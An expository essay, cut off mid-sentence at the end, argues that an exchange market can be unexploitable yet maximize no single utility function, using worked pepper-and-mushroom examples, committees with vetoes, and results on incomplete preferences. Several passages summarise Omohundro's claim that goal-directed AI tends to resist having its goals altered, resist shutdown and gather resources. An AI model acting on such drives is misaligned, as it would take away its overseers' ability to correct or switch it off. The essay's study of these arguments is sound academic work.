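# Markets that cannot be exploited yet maximize no single utility function

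## Background: preferences, money pumps and the question about markets

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit with its wants and beliefs. Its standard model of a coherent agent is the expected-utility maximizer, whose choices an observer can always describe as picking the option with the highest probability-weighted average of a single utility function. Economists often model the traders in a market as agents of this kind. But the market as a whole also accepts some trades and rejects others, so we can ask whether it maximizes a utility function too. At least when the traders only swap goods, a market can fail to maximize any single utility function even if no outsider can drain it of anything. This poses a difficulty for the argument, common in writing on advanced AI, that any system that avoids pointless losses must act like a single utility maximizer.

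### Preferences, utility and expected utility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent who prefers one option to another takes the first to be more desirable or choice-worthy. Strict preference and indifference are both defined by one relation, "at least as preferred as". If the relation holds between two options in only one direction, the agent has a strict preference; if it holds in both directions, the agent is indifferent. It can also hold in neither direction, and the question about markets arises from this third case.

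A utility function assigns a number to each option so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the agent can compare every pair and its preferences are transitive, meaning that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 describe a ranking of three holidays as well as scores of 1, 2 and 500 do.

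Deciding whether to gamble requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure these differences. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is offered a lottery that gives them a trip to Cardiff or, failing that, a trip to Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so a scale with Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 represents the same preferences. Since everyone's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, the theory gives no basis for adding one person's utility to another's. This hardly matters when one person is choosing,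 but it means a group cannot pick the option with the highest total utility without first deciding how to compare its members' scales.

Expected utility is the average that goes with these numbers. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value in money is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4, or £3. Put utilities in place of pounds, and the agent's own degrees of belief in place of the coin's known chances, and the result is the expected utility of an act *a*:

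EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*a* in *s*)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*. Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief in *s*, and U is the utility of the outcome if the agent does *a* in *s*. An expected-utility maximizer need not compute this sum or contain anything like a table of utilities. We can predict what an agent will do as long as it acts as if it computed the sum.

When does an agent act that way? Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, from 1944, gives the answer for preferences over lotteries. They have the expected-utility form exactly when they meet four conditions, the axioms of the theory:

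- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, a gamble between A and C beats B when A is likely enough and loses to B when A is unlikely enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers any chance of A (and otherwise C) to the same chance of B (and otherwise C).

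The theorem connects one description of an agent with another. It does not involve trading, losing money or being exploited, so any link to losses has to come from a separate argument.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness is the axiom that markets violate, though it looks like the most harmless of the four. It rules out lacking a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. It is easy to misread as the claim that an agent can always pick something.

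Suppose a woman may keep either the piano or the photograph albums from her parents' house, and she has no preference between them. Then someone adds a dollar to the piano. She prefers the piano with the dollar to the piano alone, so if she was indifferent between the piano and the albums, she must now prefer the piano with the dollar to the albums. Most people in her place would find that absurd, because a dollar wouldn't settle the choice for them. If she still has no preference, then she was never indifferent. She has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference between two options that remains after a small improvement to one of them.

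No utility function can describe her preferences. Giving the piano and the albums different numbers would imply a preference between them that she doesn't have, so they must have the same number. For the same reason, the piano with the dollar must have the same number as the albums. The piano would then have the same number with or without the dollar, but she prefers it with the dollar.

Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition, who identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, can argue that her preferences must be complete because she will have to leave with something. But a single choice doesn't show whether she is indifferent or has a gap in her preferences. Telling these apart takes a run of choices, in which an indifferent person takes whichever option has the extra dollar every time, whereas a person with a gap may leave the dollar behind. According to the Stanford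 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists treat preferences as judgments that explain choices, and on that reading it is easy to doubt completeness. Many think, for example, that a rational person need not be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. The more usual requirement is only that it should be *possible* to fill in the missing comparisons without breaking the other rules.

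### Money pumps and dominated strategies

The case that a sensible agent should obey the axioms rests largely on money pumps. A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Writers on AI repeat an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article from Arbital, an online encyclopedia with a large section on AI safety, adds prices to it. A traveler in Berkeley (A) would rather be in San Francisco (B), and pays $50 for a taxi. In San Francisco the traveler would rather be in San Jose (C), and pays another $50. In San Jose the traveler would rather be in Berkeley, and pays $50 to return. The traveler is then back at A with $150 less and the same preferences, so is willing to repeat the trip.

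The traveler has followed a dominated strategy, one that does worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Staying at home would have left the traveler in the same city with $150 more. We can see that this was a mistake without deciding which of the three cities is best.

However, the example only works on a traveler who never looks ahead. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, insists that a convincing pump must work on an agent who knows the whole sequence of offers in advance, since losing to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. A traveler with that knowledge reasons backwards. They would certainly pay to go home from San Jose, so taking the ride to San Jose would mean ending up back in Berkeley. Because they prefer San Francisco to Berkeley, they take the first taxi and stay in San Francisco, having paid one fare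 for a trip they wanted.

Gustafsson repairs it by changing the order of the offers. In terms of the three cities, the traveler starts in Berkeley and can first pay a small fee to stay there and receive no further offers. If the traveler declines, the next offer is a free move to San Jose, and if they decline that too, the last is a free move to San Francisco. A traveler who declines all three stays in Berkeley for free. At the last offer, the traveler would take San Francisco over Berkeley. The second offer is therefore a choice between San Jose and San Francisco, and the traveler would choose San Jose. So refusing to pay at the start means ending up in San Jose, and the traveler would rather pay the fee and stay in Berkeley. Foresight thus leads the traveler to pay for staying in a city where they could have stayed for free.

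The repaired version assumes that what it is reasonable to choose at each point depends only on the options still open, not on those already refused. Gustafsson defends this assumption. Relying on it does little to weaken the case against cyclic preferences, but the assumption becomes the main point of dispute when preferences are incomplete.

### The coherence argument

People who expect advanced AI to behave like a single-minded maximizer have drawn on these results in an argument with two premises:

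1. An agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as expected-utility maximizers.

This argument, known as the coherence argument, is attractive because it would let us predict something about machines nobody has built, whatever their internal design. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an agent that departs from expected utility is open to "resource loss with no benefit", and that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself will look for such weaknesses and remove them. In his account, humans remain irrational in unfamiliar situations because evolution repairs only the flaws that some predator or rival is currently exploiting, a limit that would not apply to a self-improving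 machine.

An agent with a fixed utility function has reason to keep anyone from altering it, because a later self with different goals would do things that score badly by its current ones. Nearly any goal also gives it reason to resist shutdown and gather resources. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, described these tendencies as "drives" that are present in sufficiently advanced systems unless something explicitly counteracts them. The coherence argument has therefore been an important part of the case that AI is dangerous by default, though never the whole case.

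Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, gave the argument its best-known form. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2017) presents expected utility as the structure on which many theorems converge, each starting from some way of failing by one's own standards. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence would take too much computation, but replies that human observers could not spot the lapses of a much more capable machine. An Arbital article adds an explanation of where coherence would come from. Programmers dislike paying for circular taxi rides, training penalizes them, and so does the system itself once it notices them. The article also allows that some predictable kind of incoherence might do the agent no harm, in which case no pressure would remove it.

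AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes from the argument only that there will be some pressure toward coherence in systems that already have goals to a minimal degree. Bales finds the first premise unsupported for continuity, because nobody has produced a true money pump for violations of it. The closest case is an agent who will pay a penny to avoid a risk however small the risk becomes, which is odd but not a guaranteed loss.

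Completeness is the larger problem. The taxi rides show what is wrong with cycles, but an agent without cycles can still have gaps in its preferences. A single gap, like the one between the piano and the albums, means the agent has no utility function. The argument must therefore show that gaps lead to losses too. If they don't, an agent with gaps can avoid exploitation without having a utility function, which is the loophole.

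### The question about markets

Financial markets are a natural place to look for a real system of this sort. They are about as hard to exploit as anything people have made, because a great many well-paid people search them for free money and take what they find. Anyone who accepts the coherence argument should then expect the market to have a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) recall in *Why Not Subagents?* that the alignment researcher John Wentworth was first drawn to the subject by the question "what's the utility function of the world's financial markets?" If that function exists, it should be central to understanding the world economy. If it does not, some part of the coherence argument must be wrong.

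In a 2019 essay, Wentworth first answered that markets in general maximize no single utility function. He argued that a market's response to an offer can depend on which trader owns what, and that this leaves gaps in its preferences that no outsider can exploit for profit. In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem establishes the first premise of the coherence argument, and that an agent can keep its preferential gaps and still avoid money pumps. Nate Soares then published *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), a reconstruction of a conversation more than a year old in which he had objected that competent traders would not pass up sure gains. Thornley had meanwhile proposed preferential gaps as a way to build AI that lets people switch it off, which gave Wentworth a reason to return to Soares's objection. Later in 2023 Wentworth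 and Lorell reversed the 2019 answer, arguing that the traders would sign contracts that fill the gaps. Sami Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) with proofs that an agent can have incomplete preferences and never follow a dominated strategy.

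## A worked example: two traders, two goods

Two traders and two goods are enough to show the problem. Alice and Bob both own peppers and mushrooms. Alice is keener on peppers and Bob on mushrooms, and the more either of them has of something, the less they want another unit of it. If *p* is the number of peppers a trader owns and *m* the number of mushrooms, their utilities are:

- Alice: 2 ln *p* + ln *m*
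- Bob: ln *p* + 2 ln *m*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount whenever a quantity doubles, whether from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. Doubling Alice's peppers therefore raises her utility twice as much as doubling her mushrooms, and the reverse is true for Bob. Both goods can be divided into fractions. Nothing is uncertain, so maximizing expected utility means maximizing utility.

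An outsider trades with Alice and Bob as a single market. When the outsider makes an offer, Alice and Bob work out what each would give and receive, and whether to also swap anything between themselves. The market accepts if some arrangement makes at least one of them better off and neither worse off, and otherwise refuses. This is a veto rule, meaning that any member of a group can block a change that would make them worse off. The traders can swap goods on the spot but cannot sign contracts about future trades. *Why Not Subagents?* later blamed this restriction for Wentworth's first answer.

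The outsider sees the total holdings (how much of each good the two traders own together) but not the allocation (how much of each good each trader owns).

### Two allocations and their prices

How many peppers would Alice give for a mushroom? The slope of ln *p* is 1/*p*, so giving up a small quantity of peppers Δ*p* costs her about 2Δ*p*/*p*. Gaining a small quantity of mushrooms Δ*m* is worth about Δ*m*/*m* to her. She breaks even when the two are equal, which gives her exchange rate:

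Δ*p*/Δ*m* = *p*/(2*m*) peppers per mushroom

The same steps for Bob give 2*p*/*m*. If their rates differ, they can both gain from a swap at a rate between the two. If the rates agree, no swap benefits both, because a trader loses by buying a mushroom above the common rate or selling one below it. Larger swaps don't help, because each further unit received is worth less than the one before. The allocation is then Pareto-efficient, meaning no reallocation makes one trader better off without making the other worse off. The common rate is the market's internal price.

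Suppose there are 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms in total. In allocation D1, Alice has 80 peppers and 50 mushrooms, and Bob has 20 peppers and 50 mushrooms. Alice's rate is 80/(2 × 50) = 0.8, and Bob's is (2 × 20)/50 = 0.8. In allocation D2, Alice has 50 peppers and 20 mushrooms, and Bob has 50 peppers and 80 mushrooms. Alice's rate is 50/(2 × 20) = 1.25, and Bob's is (2 × 50)/80 = 1.25. Both allocations are efficient and contain the same goods, but mushrooms cost over 50% more in D2 because Bob, who likes mushrooms, is richer there and bids up their price.

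| | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice (peppers, mushrooms) | 80, 50 | 50, 20 |
| Bob (peppers, mushrooms) | 20, 50 | 50, 80 |
| Totals | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Internal price, peppers per mushroom | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Outsider gives 1 pepper for 1 mushroom | accepted | refused |
| Outsider gives 1 mushroom for 1 pepper | refused | accepted |

The last two rows follow from the prices. In D1 a mushroom is worth 0.8 peppers to either trader, so trading one mushroom for a whole pepper would raise Bob's utility by about 0.008 and Alice's by about 0.005. In D2 the same trade would lower Alice's utility by about 0.012 and Bob's by about 0.005.

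In D2, Alice and Bob cannot accept the offer without leaving at least one of them worse off, even if they share it or trade with each other afterwards. At D2's price, Alice's goods are worth 50 + 1.25 × 20 = 75 peppers and Bob's are worth 50 + 1.25 × 80 = 150. Each already has the best bundle that this much wealth can buy at that price, so any bundle they like at least as well costs at least as much. To stay as well off as before, they therefore need goods worth at least 225 peppers in total. After the trade they would have 101 peppers and 99 mushrooms, worth only 224.75, so no division of these goods would be enough for both. The same reasoning rules out the reverse offer in D1.

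No utility function of the market's totals that ranks more of a good above less can describe what this market does. Acceptance in D1 suggests that 101 peppers and 99 mushrooms rank above 100 of each, and refusal in D2 suggests that they don't. Indifference between the two bundles would allow both answers, but it can't explain the market's choices at other prices. In D1 the market would give up a mushroom for as little as 0.9 peppers, while in D2 it would refuse as much as 1.2. A function that fit both choices would have to rank 100.9 peppers and 99 mushrooms at least as high as 100 of each, and 100 of each at least as high as 101.2 peppers and 99 mushrooms. With 99 mushrooms, it would therefore rank 101.2 peppers no higher than 100.9, although both traders like peppers.

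The difference in tastes matters. If Bob had the same utility function as Alice, the internal price would depend only on the totals, so shifting wealth from one to the other would not change it.

### How the same totals can come about in two ways

D1 and D2 can be the same market. Suppose Alice starts with 40 peppers and 20 mushrooms, and Bob starts with 20 peppers and 40 mushrooms. Both have an exchange rate of 1, so this allocation is efficient. Then a windfall of 40 peppers and 40 mushrooms arrives.

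If Alice receives all the peppers and 30 of the mushrooms, and Bob receives the other 10 mushrooms, they end up in D1. If Alice receives 10 peppers, and Bob receives 30 peppers and all the mushrooms, they end up in D2. Neither trader has a reason to veto either gift. An outsider who recorded only the totals would see them rise from 60 of each good to 100 of each in both cases, and could not tell from them why the traders later accepted an offer in one case and rejected the same offer in the other.

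This is path dependence, meaning that a system's later choices depend on how it reached its present visible state. Here, past trades affect later choices through the distribution of wealth, which the totals don't show. Ordinary trades can have the same effect on a smaller scale. When the market in D1 accepts a pepper for a mushroom, either Alice or Bob could make the swap. The totals are 101 and 99 either way, but a different person gains in each case.

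An outsider might do better by watching the internal price as well. With only Alice and Bob in the market this works perfectly. Setting their exchange rates equal and solving, with totals of 100 and 100, gives

price = 2 − 0.015 × (Alice's peppers)

for every efficient allocation. A price of 0.8 means that Alice has 80 peppers and a price of 1.25 means that she has 50, so the price gives the whole allocation away.

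With a third trader, this no longer holds. Carol's utility is ln *p* + ln *m*, so she weighs the two goods equally and her exchange rate is *p*/*m*. In the first case, she owns 97 of each good, while Alice has 2 peppers and 1 mushroom and Bob has 1 pepper and 2 mushrooms. In the second, Carol has 1 of each, Alice has 66 peppers and 33 mushrooms, and Bob has 33 peppers and 66 mushrooms. In both cases the totals are 100 and 100 and the price is exactly 1. An outsider then offers 150 peppers for 58 mushrooms. In the first case, Carol can take the whole deal herself and be better off. In the second, the market refuses, because keeping everyone as well off as before would take about 164 peppers. As mushrooms become scarce, a larger share of those left has to stay with Bob, who is the least willing to part with them. The market would respond to small offers the same way in both cases, because the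 price determines those responses, but its responses to a large offer can differ even when the totals and the price are the same.

### Why no outsider can drain the market

The market holds the same goods in D1 and D2, but the prices differ. To profit from the difference, an outsider would have to buy mushrooms in D1 for a little over 0.8 peppers each, move the market to D2, sell them for a little under 1.25 peppers each, and repeat. Alice would veto the move to D2 because it would give 30 of her peppers and 30 of her mushrooms to Bob.

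If the market starts from an efficient allocation and no accepted trade makes either trader worse off, then the market is inexploitable in general, meaning that no sequence of accepted trades can extract resources from it for nothing.

1. Suppose that after some sequence of accepted trades the totals have shrunk, so that the market has less of one good and no more of the other.
2. No trade along the way harmed anyone, so Alice and Bob are both at least as well off as when they started.
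3. Imagine giving the missing goods to Alice. The totals are back to what they were, Bob is no worse off than at the start, and Alice is strictly better off.
4. But this is just a different way of dividing up the original goods. If it was possible, the starting allocation could have been improved and was not efficient, which contradicts the assumption.

So the totals cannot shrink. The argument compares only the beginning with the end, so it doesn't matter how long the sequence is, how clever the outsider is, or whether the market passes through an inefficient allocation. The argument doesn't depend on the logarithms, but it does require that traders prefer having more and that their preferences are fixed and transitive, so that a trader who is no worse off at each step is no worse off overall.

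The decision theorists Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle built a general theory around this connection in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (1991). They define an arbitrage opportunity in an exchange economy as a sequence of acceptable trades that leaves the traders with less money between them and no more of any other good. They prove that no such opportunity exists exactly when there is a single list of prices such that each trader's own exchange rate for a good equals its price if they hold any of it, and is no higher if they hold none. With peppers as the money, this means that Alice's and Bob's rates agree. The proof uses only the trades that they would accept from their current holdings, and does not assume that their preferences are complete or transitive.

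This last feature explains how a market can pass every test for arbitrage and still lack a utility function. The theorem guarantees a price at the current allocation but does not constrain how that price relates to the price at another allocation. The price is 0.8 at D1 and 1.25 at D2, and each prevents outsiders from making a free profit at that allocation. A utility function of the totals would also require allocations with the same totals to have the same price.

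Nau (2025) has since proposed, in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, avoiding arbitrage as a single standard of rationality for individuals and groups. For money, the standard is "don't throw it away or allow your pocket to be picked". The proof above rules out having one's pocket picked, but it does not rule out throwing money away by refusing offers that together would have guaranteed a gain.

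### A market that someone can drain, once

The assumption that the traders start from an efficient allocation is essential. Suppose instead that Alice has 50 peppers and 20 mushrooms, and Bob has 20 peppers and 50 mushrooms. For a small trade, Alice would give up to 1.25 peppers per mushroom, and Bob would accept anything over 0.8. Each has so much of the good they prefer that both would gain by swapping some of it for the other.

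If Alice and Bob haven't noticed this, a middleman can profit. He buys a mushroom from Bob for 0.9 peppers and sells it to Alice for 1.1. Both traders are better off, and he keeps 0.2 peppers that came from the market. He can do it again, but each deal narrows the gap between their rates. After the first, Alice's rate has fallen from 1.25 to about 1.16 and Bob's has risen from 0.8 to about 0.85.

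*The Coefficient of Resource Utilization* (Debreu, 1951) proposes a measure of the "dead loss" of an economy that is not Pareto-efficient. The coefficient is the smallest fraction of the available resources that would keep everyone as well off as they are now. For Alice and Bob, this means giving Alice about 46.4 peppers and 23.2 mushrooms and Bob the reverse, which uses about 69.6 of each good out of 70, so the coefficient is 0.995. A middleman who takes equal amounts of both goods can therefore get about 0.38 of each out of this market, and no sequence of trades will get him more. In D1 or D2 the coefficient is 1, so he can take nothing.

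Alice and Bob can also equalize their rates without the middleman. If Alice gives Bob 3⅓ peppers for 3⅓ mushrooms, both their rates become 1. They share the whole gain, and a middleman who arrives afterwards cannot profit. This kind of exploitation happens only once in the sense that each profitable deal uses up some of the inefficiency that made it possible, whereas the taxi traveler could be charged again after every loop.

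*The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (Radford, 1945) gives a well-known example of the middleman's trade. Captured soldiers in a transit camp in Italy began by bartering the contents of their Red Cross parcels, such as a non-smoker's cigarettes for a friend's chocolate. Stories went round of a padre who set off through the camp with a tin of cheese and five cigarettes and came back with a complete parcel as well as the cheese and cigarettes. The story is only camp gossip, but one would expect such profits among people who had not yet learned one another's exchange rates. Nau and McCardle expect an economy to end up free of arbitrage because a few people like the padre would be enough to eliminate it.

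### Soares's version of the example

In Soares's dialogue, the character who speaks for Wentworth uses a similar market, in which Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. Their utilities use logarithms to base 10 and base 100, which changes the scale but not the preferences. As here, Alice gives peppers twice the weight of mushrooms, and Bob does the reverse.

An outsider offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. In one case, Alice has 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms and Bob has almost nothing, so the decision is Alice's, and she accepts. In the other, Bob has 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, Alice has almost nothing, and Bob refuses. Soares presents both cases as equilibria at a price of 3 peppers per mushroom, so whether the market accepts the trade depends on a distribution of wealth that the price doesn't reveal.

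The arithmetic inverts a factor in the slope of the logarithm. With those holdings, Alice's exchange rate is 0.75 and Bob's is 12, so they are not in equilibrium at 3 or at any other price. The two ratios of peppers to mushrooms should be swapped, so that at a price of 3 Alice has six times as many peppers as mushrooms and Bob has one and a half times as many. The example then works with a larger offer of 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms, if the rich trader starts with 20,000 mushrooms and peppers in the corrected ratio. A rich Alice accepts because she needs only about 49,700 peppers, and a rich Bob refuses because he needs 90,000.

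Even when repaired, the example shows less than D1 and D2 do, because its two cases have the same price but very different totals, about 120,000 peppers in one and 30,000 in the other. A single agent may answer the same offer differently depending on what it already owns, so some utility function of the totals can fit both answers. For the figures as Soares printed them, Alice's utility function is one example. An agent who had it and owned everything would accept in the first case and refuse in the second. To rule out every such function, the totals have to be the same in both cases.

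Soares says in a footnote that the example depends on starting from different distributions of wealth, and asks whether anyone has a simple example that doesn't. The windfall example above is a partial answer, since both of its histories begin with the same allocation. But the difference between them still has to come from outside the market, through who receives the gift.

### Ranking allocations instead of totals

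Soares's reply to the example does not depend on its arithmetic. He says there was never any guarantee that traders with preferences over goods would add up to an agent with preferences over the same goods. He thinks the natural guess is that the market has preferences over allocations. It may reasonably treat "Alice gains a pepper and loses a mushroom" and "Bob gains a pepper and loses a mushroom" as different outcomes, in which case its hidden state results only from describing the outcomes too coarsely.

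This resolves the path dependence. Once the description of a state includes who owns what, D1 and D2 are different states, so the system can behave differently in each without inconsistency. Wentworth used the same approach in his 2019 essay, where someone prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. If "New York" is split into two states, one for each way of getting there, the preferences no longer contradict each other. The same approach works for any path-dependent system if states are split until the history makes no further difference.

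But does the market have a utility function over these finer states? By the formulas above, Alice's utility is 12.68 in D1 and 10.82 in D2, and Bob's is 10.82 in D1 and 12.68 in D2. Alice therefore vetoes a move from D1 to D2, and Bob vetoes a move from D2 to D1, so the market stays in whichever state it starts in.

The market is also not indifferent between D1 and D2. If Alice gets one extra pepper in D2, the market prefers this improved D2 to the original, since Alice gains and Bob loses nothing. But Alice would still refuse to move from D1 to the improved D2, where her utility would be 10.86, and Bob would still refuse to move from the improved D2 to D1. This is a preferential gap, like the one between the piano and the albums, so no utility function over allocations fits this market either.

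Adding the traders' utilities would give a complete ranking of allocations, but this market doesn't follow that ranking. On the scales used here, the sum is 23.50 in both D1 and D2 and slightly higher in the improved D2, so a maximizer of the sum would move from D1 to the improved D2, while the market with vetoes would stay at D1. Unequal weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities would favor one allocation or the other, but the traders' preferences don't determine which weights to use.

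Gaps like this are unavoidable as long as the traders have vetoes. If the market preferred one efficient allocation to another with the same totals, moving to it would help somebody and harm nobody, so the other allocation would not be efficient. With 100 of each good, there is a continuous range of efficient allocations, from those where Alice owns almost everything to those where Bob does, and the market ranks none of them above any other. Its preferences still contain no cycles. Every accepted move leaves someone better off and no one worse off, so a series of moves can never lead back to the start.

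In the dialogue, Wentworth's side similarly answers that a market whose members each have a veto will have no preference between some options, even when those options are allocations. Soares accepts that this follows from the veto rule, but he denies that competent traders would apply the rule to each offer separately if they would both miss a sure gain by doing so.

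## Describing incomplete preferences as a committee with vetoes

Alice and Bob each maximize a utility function, but the market they form has preferential gaps because either of them can veto a change. Wentworth's 2019 essay works in the opposite direction, showing that we can describe any system whose preferences over finitely many options contain gaps but no cycles as a committee of utility maximizers who must all agree before anything changes. A market is one such committee. Wentworth proposed using these committees as models in most places where people now use a single utility function.

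### From a preference graph to a committee

In Wentworth's example, an agent can have a plain pizza, a pepperoni pizza, a mushroom pizza, or one with both toppings. The agent prefers any topping to none, and both toppings to one. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni.

We can draw the agent's preferences as a graph, with an arrow from each pizza to every pizza the agent would swap it for. The agent prefers pizza A to pizza B exactly when a path of arrows leads from B to A. No path connects pepperoni and mushroom in either direction, and no path returns to its starting point, so the preferences are acyclic. Mathematicians call a transitive ranking with no cycles a partial order, and it may leave some pairs unranked.

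We can always extend a partial order into a complete list. One such list for the pizzas, from worst to best, is plain, pepperoni, mushroom, both. If each pizza's utility is its place on the list, utility rises whenever the agent would accept a swap. But this list also ranks mushroom above pepperoni, a preference the agent doesn't have. The agent doesn't prefer pepperoni to mushroom either, so reversing their order doesn't fix the problem. Wentworth keeps both lists and gives each to a different member of a committee.

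| | Pepperoni fan | Mushroom fan |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

Each member vetoes any swap that lowers their own utility. Neither objects to an extra topping. The pepperoni fan blocks a swap from pepperoni to mushroom and the mushroom fan blocks the reverse, so the committee behaves exactly as the agent does. A single member could not reproduce this behavior, because they would have to either prefer one of the two toppings or be indifferent between them.

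The same method works for any acyclic preferences over finitely many options:

1. Take two options, *x* and *y*, with no path between them, and add an arrow from *x* to *y*. This cannot create a cycle, because a cycle would need a path from *y* back to *x*.
2. Sort the options into a list so that every arrow points upward. Some option must have no arrows leading into it, since otherwise we could follow arrows backward forever without repeating an option, which is impossible when there are finitely many. Put that option at the bottom, remove it and repeat.
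3. The finished list respects all the agent's preferences and ranks *y* above *x*. Adding an arrow from *y* to *x* instead produces a list that ranks them the other way.
4. Do this for every unranked pair, and make each list one member's utility function.

If the agent prefers one option to another, every member agrees. If the agent has a preference gap between two options, at least one member objects to swapping the first for the second, and at least one objects to the reverse swap. If the agent is indifferent between two options, every member can rank them equally.

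This recipe often produces more members than necessary. The smallest number of lists needed is the order dimension of the preferences, a concept that Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller introduced in 1941. The pizza agent's preferences have dimension two. Roberts applied the concept to decision-making in *What If Utility Functions Do Not Exist?* (1970), a report for the RAND Corporation, long before Wentworth did. When no utility function fits, Roberts suggests looking for the fewest scales such that one option is preferred to another exactly when it is higher on all of them. The report's examples include several judges rating officers for promotion, and planners comparing transport systems under several contingencies.

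A committee's vetoes determine which changes are acceptable, but not which acceptable change will happen. For example, an agent with a plain pizza might be offered a choice of pepperoni or mushroom, when every committee member considers both an improvement but they disagree about which is better. When a reader raised this case, Wentworth answered that the outcome depends on internal structure that the preferences leave out. A market's outcome is likewise undetermined when an outsider's offer would benefit either of two traders.

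### How many members it takes

*A characterization of two-agent Pareto representable orderings* (Candeal, 2023) shows that two committee members are enough for any partial order on up to five options, but six options can require three. Candeal's six-option example can be pictured as the six pizzas with either one or two toppings chosen from pepperoni, mushroom and olive. The agent prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the other's toppings and one more.

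Someone on the committee must rank pepperoni alone above mushroom-and-olive, or nobody would veto trading the first for the second. This member ranks mushroom-and-olive at least as high as mushroom alone or olive alone, so pepperoni is their favorite single topping. By the same argument, somebody's favorite is mushroom and somebody's is olive. No one can have two favorites, so the committee needs three members.

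With 20 toppings, the 20 single-topping pizzas and the 20 pizzas that lack just one topping require a committee of 20 members. No set of 40 options needs more, because Hiraguchi proved in 1951 that the number of members needed never exceeds half the number of options when there are at least four. The same 20 members, each caring about one topping, could also handle all 1,048,576 combinations of toppings, so the size of the committee depends much more on the structure of the preferences than on the number of options.

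Preferences without much structure can require large committees. A system described by a million yes-or-no facts has 2^1,000,000 possible states. Suppose we put these states in a row, flip a coin for each pair to decide whether the agent prefers the later state to the earlier one, and add any further preferences that transitivity requires. Results on random orders imply that a committee would need roughly 1,000 to 1,200 members to represent these preferences. Real preferences are probably far more regular, since people and organizations tend to care about a limited number of things, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a small committee.

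### Splitting a state by its history

Path-dependent systems do not seem to fit this scheme. Wentworth's traveler reverses their preference between New York and Boston depending on where they came from, so the preferences form a cycle if we draw only the visible states.

Splitting each city by the traveler's route removes the cycle and gives four states. The traveler prefers New York-via-Washington to Boston-via-Washington, and Boston-via-Philadelphia to New York-via-Philadelphia. The traveler has no preference between a Washington state and a Philadelphia state. A committee of two can represent these preferences. One member ranks both Washington states above both Philadelphia states, and the other does the reverse. Both share the traveler's preference between the two cities on each route.

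However, a single utility function would predict the traveler's choices just as well. It could assign 2 to the preferred city in each pair and 1 to the other. Some Washington and Philadelphia states then get equal utility, but that never affects a choice, because nobody can offer the traveler a different past. In the market, however, someone can propose moving from D1 to the improved D2, and Alice will refuse. So splitting states removes the apparent contradiction in path-dependent behavior, but only refusals like Alice's show that one utility function isn't enough.

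Splitting can also explain away too much. Suppose we include the number of taxi rides so far in the state of the traveler who circles between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose. The traveler then never returns to the same state, so there is no cycle, and a utility function that counts rides fits the behavior. The requirement that preferences be acyclic therefore rules nothing out until we decide what counts as a state, but after that it is demanding. Wentworth compares it to the condition that lets physicists describe an electric field by a potential, which is that moving a charge between two points takes the same energy along every path. Most conceivable fields don't meet it.

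### Committees that face gambles

Wentworth's proof covers only choices between certain outcomes. The essay leaves open whether committees of maximizers can also describe systems that face uncertainty, but economists had already answered much of this question. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called completeness "very dubious" and briefly imagined a utility with several components, according to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021). *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) then gave the first systematic account of expected utility without the axiom. Aumann's utility function gives a higher expected utility to whatever the agent prefers, but it also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked.

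An exact description requires a set of utility functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that such a set exists when preferences satisfy the other standard axioms. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, states a version for lotteries over a finite or countably infinite list of outcomes. Write *p* ≿ *q* when the agent finds lottery *p* at least as preferred as lottery *q*. This relation is transitive and continuous, satisfies independence, and ranks every lottery at least as high as itself, exactly when there is a set *U* of utility functions such that

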